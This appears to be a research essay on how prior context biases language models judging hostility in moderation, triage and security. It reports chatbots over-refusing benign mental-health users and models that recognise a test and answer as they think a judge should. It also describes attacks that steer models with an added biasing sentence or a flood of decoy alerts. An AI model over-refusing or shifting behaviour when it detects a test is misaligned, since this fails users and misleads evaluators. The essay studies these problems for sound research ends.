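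Han and colleagues treat both results as signs of contamination, but a model could produce either by understanding the question, since an item about being talkative clearly concerns extraversion. Their memory tests are more convincing, and the results are more mixed. When asked for an item by its number, the average model gave an answer no closer to the real item than a general description of the trait was. GPT-5 did much better, and it filled in a missing keyword correctly 79% of the time, compared with an average of 39%.

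A model that has learned the standard innocent explanation for the laughing teenagers might give it after every history in the five-condition experiment, which would look like a fixed judgment. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2025) advises against reusing published items word for word and recommends testing parallel versions. New messages are therefore safer, provided people first confirm that the messages are ambiguous. A few AIHQ vignettes could stay in as a check. If the history changes a model's judgments of the new messages but not of the published vignettes, the model may be remembering the vignettes.

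Models may also recognise the experiment. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) collected the instructions from 576 simulations of social behaviour and asked six recent models what each one was testing. The models were right in 65.2% of cases. Older models were right in 50.8% of cases in a pilot, but it covered a smaller set of papers, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. Recognition was most common for classic games about cooperation and least common for psychological assessments, which are closer to this experiment.

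Ten threats followed by one strangely vague message would make the experiment's purpose easy to guess, and a model might then give the answer it associates with a fair-minded judge. Mixing ordinary messages among the test items would make the task look more like routine moderation. The experimenter can also show the model the full prompt in a separate run and ask what the study is about. Naming the hypothesis when asked doesn't prove that a model acts on it, so the experimenter can then check whether the results differ for prompts that give the purpose away.

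In the same audit, 50.6% of the prompts constrained the simulation in ways that determined its outcome. In this experiment, a system prompt that told the model to "stay alert to threats" or to assume good faith would have the same effect.

### Missing answers and biased graders

Some answers will be refusals, and others will be too vague to classify. These distort the comparison most when they are more common in one condition than in another, as they were in AMEL. Suppose a model answers all 100 questions in a fresh context, 30 of them with "hostile". After a hostile history, it refuses 20 questions and answers "hostile" to 32 of the other 80. If the refusals are left out, the "hostile" rate rises from 30% to 40%. But the rate after the hostile history would be 32% if all 20 missing answers had been "harmless", and 52% if they had all been "hostile". Researchers should report that whole range.

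A reply such as "I can't tell without knowing who sent this" needs its own category, separate from refusals, because it may be the best answer available for an ambiguous message. Gupta and Tanwisuth similarly distinguish refusing a request from asking for clarification, two responses that many safety tests count as the same.

The scoring software can also make mistakes. When Cacioli had people check a sample of its scores, it had missed 30.1% of the correct answers, often because the model had been wordy or had used a name missing from the answer list. Such errors matter less if they are equally common in every condition. But a model may well give longer answers after a hostile conversation, so the experimenter has to check each condition separately.

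Free-text answers usually need a language model to grade them. If the grader sees the history, as it did in MentalLoom, the history may influence its labels. Gupta and Tanwisuth avoided this by giving their grader only the response. It classified each response three times under differently worded instructions, and a panel settled the disagreements. Withholding the history doesn't completely hide the condition, since an answer might mention "his earlier threats". It also doesn't correct a grader that is generally too quick to label explanations hostile. People should therefore also score a sample from every condition without seeing the histories.

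### Counting the evidence correctly

As with the repeated snake prompt, a thousand answers about Martin's message would be evidence about only one message. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models mention, shows how much this matters. Four models answered each of 120 prompts five times, which made 2,400 answers. Answers to the same prompt resembled each other, with a correlation of 0.258. The standard correction divides the number of answers by

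1 + (answers per prompt − 1) × correlation = 1 + 19 × 0.258 ≈ 5.9

so the 2,400 answers carried about as much information as 407 independent ones. With the same correlation, collecting ten times as many answers to those prompts would raise the figure only to about 459. New prompts would add far more.

The simplest remedy is to average the repeated answers to each item and calculate the margin of error from the differences between items, as *GYROval* (2026) recommends. Because every message appears in all five conditions, the experimenter can calculate a context shift for each message and see how much the shifts vary. For more complicated designs, a mixed-effects model can estimate separately how much of the variation comes from the items. Chen and colleagues used one for their gratitude scenes, and treated 30 runs of a model as 30 answers from one judge rather than as 30 participants.

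The histories are a sample as well. If the hostile condition always uses the same quarrel about a parking space, the results may depend on something peculiar to that quarrel, such as the word "park". Small changes in wording can have large effects. In *The Unsampled Truth*, Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) gave personality questionnaires to 13 models playing five different characters. They also made changes to the prompt that shouldn't matter, such as labelling the options A to E instead of 1 to 5. On average, answers to two prompts with the same meaning differed by between half a point and one point on a five-point scale. For many items, these changes explained more of the variation in answers than the choice of character did. All the models had 14 billion parameters or fewer, so current chatbots may be less sensitive to wording, but that needs testing.

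Each of the four conditions with a history therefore needs several histories about different events, matched for length and for the number of people they mention. Eight histories per condition, plus the fresh context, would give 33 possible beginnings. Forty ambiguous, forty hostile and forty harmless messages, each with the answer options in both orders, would require 33 × 120 × 2 = 7,920 prompts per model. If the provider hides the probabilities and each prompt needs 30 runs, that becomes 237,600 calls per model, nearly three times as many as AMEL made to twelve models. Reducing the number of runs would be better than reducing the number of messages or histories.

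## Effects in content moderation, triage and security work

Companies and clinics already use language models for judgments like the one about Martin's message. The designers of these systems decide how much earlier material the model receives with each item. Because most items are harmless, a context shift of even two percentage points can cause many of them to be wrongly flagged.

### The cost of a small shift

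Suppose a platform has a model check 100,000 messages, of which 1% are hostile. In a fresh context, the model catches 90% of the hostile messages and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. With other people's quarrels in its context, it catches 92% and wrongly flags 7%. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Fresh context | With the quarrels |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile messages flagged (of 1,000) | 900 | 920 |
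| Harmless messages flagged (of 99,000) | 4,950 | 6,930 |
| Precision | 900/5,850 = 15.4% | 920/7,850 = 11.7% |

The model catches 20 more hostile messages and flags 1,980 more harmless ones, or 99 more false alarms for each extra catch. Its sensitivity hardly changes (d′ 2.93 to 2.88), but its criterion falls from 0.18 to 0.04.

The change is worthwhile only if missing a hostile message does at least 99 times as much harm as flagging a harmless one, which depends on what happens to flagged messages. That threshold also depends on the base rate. If 20% of the messages were hostile, as might be true of messages that users had already reported, the same change would catch 400 more hostile messages and add 1,600 false alarms, or four for each extra catch.

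### Content moderation

Besides the message it is judging, a moderation model may receive the message being answered, the rest of the thread, details about the sender, and its own earlier verdicts. The message being answered usually helps clarify intent. For example, "Do it tonight" is friendly encouragement as a reply to someone who wants to ask for a pay rise, but cruel as a reply to someone who has written about suicide.

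#### The word "you"

Some evidence on the effect of that context comes from research on toxicity, which is related to hostile intent but not the same. In *"You" Is Not Toxic*, Yue (2026) compared language models' labels for 1.25 million comments from news sites with those of crowd workers, who had judged each comment alone. A comment counted as toxic if at least half of its raters called it toxic or very toxic. By that standard, 7.6% of the comments were toxic, while Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged 22%.

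Many of Haiku's false alarms were comments addressed to someone. Among the comments the crowd considered non-toxic, Haiku flagged 12% of those without "you" or a related word such as "your", and 51% of those with four or more. A single crowd worker, judged against the others, flagged 6% and 10% of these two groups. Haiku flagged "I recommend you also read this awesome article" as toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you".

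The pattern was just as strong in comments that no rater had objected to, where Haiku's flag rate rose from 8.3% to 42.9%. This suggests that the pattern isn't explained by comments with many uses of "you" being rude in ways that most raters missed. Yue also edited clearly non-toxic replies at least two levels down in a thread. Replacing "you" with third-person words lowered Haiku's flag rate from 28.4% to 19.5%. In similar replies that mentioned "they" but not "you", the reverse edit raised it from 9.8% to 14.6%, so the word itself causes some of the false alarms.

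A model may treat "I know where you park" as suspicious partly because it contains "you". But a model that ignored the word would miss some real threats, since "I know where they park" doesn't threaten the person who receives it. The edit lowered Haiku's flag rate on toxic comments too, from 74.0% to 65.1%.

The bias distorts how toxicity appears to change over a conversation, because people address each other more often as a thread goes on. Among non-toxic comments, 23% of those that start a thread contain "you" or a related word, compared with 61% of those six or more replies down. With each level of reply, toxicity rose by 0.93 percentage points according to Haiku's labels but fell by 0.12 points according to the crowd's. In a 5% sample of the articles, replacing "you" throughout removed two thirds of the difference between Haiku and the crowd.

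Haiku judged each comment without the rest of the thread, so this false rise is not a context shift. But someone who noticed a model flagging more messages late in a conversation could easily mistake the rise for one.

#### Adding the parent comment

Yue also had the models judge each reply together with its parent, the comment it answers. Haiku's false rise grew, even though the parent could have shown that the "you" was part of an ordinary exchange. Among replies, the difference between Haiku's slope and the crowd's went from 1.29 to 1.59 points per level, while the difference for Claude Sonnet 5.5 hardly changed (1.41 and 1.42).

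The original crowd workers hadn't seen the parents, so the comparison might be unfair to the models. However, a separate group of raters judged 9,903 of the replies with the parent in view. Toxicity fell by 0.13 points per level in their labels and rose by 1.92 in Haiku's. The raters who saw the parent called 1.2% of the replies toxic, compared with 7.2% for the original raters, which suggests that the parent often reveals a harmless meaning, though the two groups may have differed in other ways.

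Pronouns explain less of the false rise when the context includes the parent comment. Where the reply, its parent or both addressed someone, replacing "you" in both comments removed only 25% of Haiku's false rise and 48% of Sonnet's. When both comments addressed someone, Haiku wrongly flagged 36% of non-toxic replies at the first level and 50% at the fifth or deeper. With "you" replaced, it still wrongly flagged 30% and 41%. Something else about a back-and-forth exchange, perhaps the disagreement in it, seems to make Haiku more likely to call a harmless reply toxic. This result fits the view that context adds hostility better than the rest of the evidence does.

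A second measure points the other way. Researchers say that toxicity spreads if toxic comments tend to receive toxic replies, and Yue measured this with a risk ratio:

risk ratio = P(reply is toxic | parent is toxic) / P(reply is toxic | parent is not toxic)

A ratio of 1 means that toxic comments receive toxic replies no more often than other comments do. On the replies that both groups of raters had judged, the ratios were these:

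| Who labelled the comments | Reply alone | Reply with its parent |
|---|---|---|
| People | 2.48 | 3.36 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.46 | 1.24 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.67 | 1.28 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.70 | 0.98 |

With the parent in view, people's labels showed more spread, while the models' labels showed less. In Qwen's labels the link disappeared altogether.

Part of the reason is a contrast effect. In the full set of comments, Haiku caught 73% of toxic replies to civil comments when it had the parent comment in its context, compared with 65% without it. For toxic replies to toxic comments, including the parent raised the rate only from 68% to 69%. The gap between replies to civil and toxic comments was wider in Qwen, which caught 27% and 17% of the toxic replies, respectively. A model might flag an insult in a friendly thread but let the same insult pass in a thread full of insults, just as DeepSeek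 approved fewer refund requests when it had stronger claims to compare them with.

#### Why an overall score can miss the problem

Changing the prompt didn't solve the problem. Haiku's false rise grew by 0.26 points per level when the prompt stated that addressing someone isn't toxic in itself, and by 0.83 when Haiku reasoned at length before answering. Eight labelled examples brought Haiku's labels slightly closer to people's overall (Cohen's kappa rose from 0.25 to 0.27) but increased the false rise by 0.29 points.

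A hypothetical case from Yue shows how this can happen. Suppose that 10% of comments are toxic at each of seven levels in a thread, and that a model catches 80% of them. It wrongly flags 5% of the non-toxic comments at the top level and one percentage point more at each level below. Because 90% of comments are non-toxic, toxicity will appear to rise by 0.9 percentage points per level, although the true rate is constant. The model's kappa is still 0.58, which looks respectable. A platform that checks its model against human labels should therefore compare the false alarm rates early and late in conversations, as well as checking the overall score.

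All seven language models in the comparison flagged non-toxic comments with four or more second-person words at least three times as often as those with none. Haiku also flagged comments containing "you" too often on Reddit, Gab and Wikipedia talk pages. It didn't in conversations between people and chatbots, where most messages address the other party anyway. The bias may therefore matter less when a company monitors what users write to its chatbot.

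#### Who wrote the message

The sender's identity is another kind of context that can help in judging the intent of some messages. For example, a slur may be an attack when an outsider uses it, but members of the group it targets may use it as a reclaimed word.

Davidson (2025), in *Multimodal large language models can make context-sensitive hate speech evaluations*, tested whether models that accept both images and text consider context when judging hate speech. Davidson gave the models a hate speech policy and simulated social media posts that varied in slurs, user demographics and other details, then compared their decisions with those of 1,854 people. The larger and more advanced models used context in much the same way as people did. Biases linked to demographics and to particular words were still widespread, especially in smaller models, and some models reacted strongly to visual signs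 of the user's identity. *Auditing multimodal large language models for context-aware content moderation*, an earlier paper on GPT-4o, also reports that the model followed people's norms about reclaimed slurs. By contrast, the Annenberg School for Communication reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral's moderation system treated slurs as harmful even in positive sentences.

Prompting could make the models in Davidson's experiments more sensitive to context, but it couldn't remove the sensitivity. A platform that doesn't want the sender's identity to affect a verdict should therefore leave the identity out of the input instead of telling the model to ignore it.

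Weak context may have the most influence in the hardest cases. In Davidson's *AI reasoning effort mirrors human decision time on content moderation tasks* (2025), people and three models chose which of two simulated posts was more likely to break a policy like Twitter's. When both posts used the same slur, or neither used one, people took about 4.5 seconds longer and the models wrote more reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the only model that revealed its reasoning, usually noted that equally offensive posts both broke the policy, then turned to other details, sometimes including the user's identity and the post's engagement. Engagement is very weak evidence of what the writer meant. However, unusually long reasoning could help a platform pick out the messages that a person should check.

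Identity can also mislead a model when it has no bearing on the message. *Evaluating the Impact of Racial Cues on MLLMs Judgements* (Kamruzzaman and Kim, 2025) found that four open-source models were far more likely to call the same utterance "very offensive" when the text attributed it to a Black persona. The University of Queensland (2026) reports that giving a model itself a political persona also changed how readily it detected hate speech. In larger models, left-wing and right-wing personas were more sensitive to hate against their own political side.

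These experiments measure whether a post is offensive or breaks a policy, and none of them gives the model an earlier conversation. But they show that the same kind of context can be informative for one message and misleading for another.

### Triage

A model that does triage, deciding which cases need attention first, may have the patient's earlier messages, a clinical note and a colleague's opinion in its context. It judges danger rather than hostility, so evidence from triage bears only indirectly on how models attribute intent. The patient's own history is often highly informative. "I can't do this any more" suggests a much higher risk of suicide after a message about saving up pills than after a week of messages about exam revision.

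#### One added sentence

Pan, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine*, tested 15 models on 415 multiple-choice cases. Each case combined a clinical note with the patient's own account and asked about, for example, risk, urgency or treatment. The tested model answered the original case five times, and its most common answer became the baseline. A second language model, acting as an attacker, then changed the wording but not the illness, and the tested model answered five more times.

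In one version, the attacker added one sentence to the clinical note to trigger a known reasoning bias. The sentence might mention a department head's opinion, a similar case from the week before, or the risk of a lawsuit. The most common answer changed in 81.1% of cases, averaged over the models. In another version, the attacker rewrote the patient's account to sound angry, assertive, anxious, depressed or optimistic, and the answer changed in 24.1% of cases. It changed in 24.0% of cases when the attacker altered the patient's social identity, and in 23.9% when the attacker altered the patient's way of speaking.

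These figures are closer to a worst case than to what a clinic should expect, because the attacker had the model's first answer and chose the sentence or emotion that seemed most likely to change it. Some answers might also have changed after any rewording. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and the Claude models among them were the most resistant.

The percentages include every changed answer, even changes towards less urgent care, so they don't show that emotional language makes models judge cases as more dangerous. Some of the changes may have been reasonable. A department head's opinion is evidence about the right treatment, just as a listing price is evidence about a house in Thorstad's example, and Pan and colleagues deliberately limited the details of each case. We can't tell how many of the 81.1% were errors without knowing how much weight each added sentence deserved.

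The emotional test also left out psychiatric cases, because the patient's emotion is part of what has to be assessed. The test therefore doesn't cover the cases where it matters most that a model can distinguish distress from danger.

#### When a model treats a user as a risk

The evidence on mental health comes from people's accounts. In *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) surveyed 32 people who used chatbots for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals about refusals, including replies that steer the conversation elsewhere. They then interviewed six of the users and ten of the professionals.

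Many users said a chatbot had mistaken an innocent purpose for a risky one. One man mentioned that a single drink now made him tired, unlike when he was young, and the chatbot replied that it couldn't give medical advice. Another user was thinking about ritual uses of a prayer when the chatbot said it couldn't break curses. A third felt "kind of betrayed" when the chatbot wouldn't help during an online conflict. Users described feeling insulted and watched. One professional warned that a person who already felt hopeless might conclude that even the AI didn't want to help.

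A model may refuse because of a rule about medical advice that applies whatever the user's purpose, and the user then experiences the rule as suspicion. A refusal therefore doesn't prove that the model misjudged anyone's intent. The sample is also small. Only 13 of the 32 users had personally received a refusal, and the example refusals in the survey came from news reports and Reddit discussions, where people mostly describe bad experiences. On a scale from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful), professionals rated those examples slightly higher than users did, with averages of 4.07 and 3.64.

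The professionals mainly suggested finding out more before deciding. When a chatbot refused to tell a user where to find methamphetamine, one professional understood the refusal but said she would ask what the person hoped to get from the drug. Another described how clinicians assess suicidal thoughts. They ask whether the person has a plan, has the means to carry it out and has tried before, and their concern grows with each "yes". A model that asks these questions can use the answers as context, so it doesn't have to infer danger from the tone of a message.

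Users in the interviews also wanted models to ask a clarifying question before refusing. CarryOnBench gives some reason to think this would work, since models provided much more of the useful information after users explained themselves. A person with bad intentions can give a false answer, and the interviewees recognised that safeguards have to allow for this.

Triage can also justify a lower threshold for flagging than moderation. Ninety-nine false alarms for each additional person in danger it identifies may be acceptable if a flag leads only to a gentle question, but they are much harder to accept if a flag sends police to someone's home. One user feared this could happen after an unnecessary call to a crisis line.

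### Security work

In security work, the item is often an alert about an unusual login, file transfer or email. The prior context is usually earlier alerts and the decisions that analysts or the model made about them. There is little evidence on how this context affects models. Chu and Chen (2025), in *Weaponizing cognitive bias in autonomous systems*, found that cues with no real bearing on a threat could change what language models treated as a surveillance priority. That finding doesn't show how a run of earlier alerts affects the next judgment, so for now any prediction has to rely on results from other tasks.

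Suppose an employee's account logs in from abroad at three in the morning. An alert that the same account copied thousands of files an hour earlier should make an attack seem more likely, and a travel booking for that week should make it seem less likely. An alert from another company is usually irrelevant unless the same internet address appears in both. A rule that kept only alerts about the same person would drop some useful evidence.

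Duplicate alerts are a particular danger, because one event can set off several. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one login in 1,000 is an attack and that an attack is 20 times as likely as a normal login to trigger an alert. One alert moves the odds of an attack from 1:999 to 20:999, a probability of about 2%. If the login triggers three alerts for the same reason, the probability should stay at about 2%. A model that treated the alerts as independent would multiply the odds by 20 three times, to 8,000:999, or about 89%.

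Past decisions could cause the opposite error. When most alerts are false alarms, the model sees a long run of "harmless" verdicts. A model that follows recorded decisions, as DeepSeek did with refund requests, might then label a real attack harmless. An attacker could exploit this by setting off many harmless alerts first. Not every model follows recorded decisions, so a security team would have to test its own model with real alerts placed after long runs of false ones.

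### What to keep and what to drop

A model should receive the history that is informative about the item it has to judge. For the three uses, that gives roughly this division:

| Use | Keep | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| Moderation | The message being answered, earlier messages between the same people, and the sender's identity where it changes the meaning | Quarrels between other people, verdicts on other messages, engagement figures, political personas |
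| Triage | The patient's statements about plans, means and past attempts, and answers to clarifying questions | Other patients' cases, the model's earlier refusals and risk ratings |
| Security | Alerts that share an account, machine or address, with duplicates merged, and known travel or maintenance | Unrelated alerts, runs of earlier verdicts |

The hardest decision is whether to include the parent comment. A model can't interpret "Do it tonight" without it, but in Yue's experiments it increased the false rise and barely helped models catch toxic replies to toxic comments. A platform could have the model judge each reply with and without the parent, and send the reply to a person if the verdicts differ. This doubles the number of model calls, but the platform could do it only for replies that are unclear on their own.

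A colleague's opinion is also hard to handle, because the model may give it too much weight even if it is good evidence. A clinic can run the model first without the opinion and then with it. If the model's judgment changes a lot, the clinician can decide whether the opinion justifies the change.

A system can drop an old verdict and keep the facts behind it. If a moderator acted on a threat that Martin sent last month, the threat should stay in the context, but the label "hostile" can go. The simplest way to do this is to judge every item in a fresh context and have the software copy in the relevant facts. That way, the system doesn't rely on interleaving to balance out the verdicts.

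Unrelated messages can still be informative in one way, because they may show that hostility has become more common. During a coordinated attack on a forum, the share of hostile messages might rise from 1% to 5%, and the estimate for every new message should then rise too. Filling the context with the attackers' messages is a risky way to achieve this, and Laubrock's results suggest that chatbots may overreact even to a plainly stated base rate. If the model's probabilities are accurate at the usual base rate, the software can make the correction afterwards by multiplying the odds by

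(5/95) / (1/99) ≈ 5.2

If the model had given a message a 10% probability of being hostile (odds of 1:9), the odds would rise to about 5.2:9, a probability of 37%.
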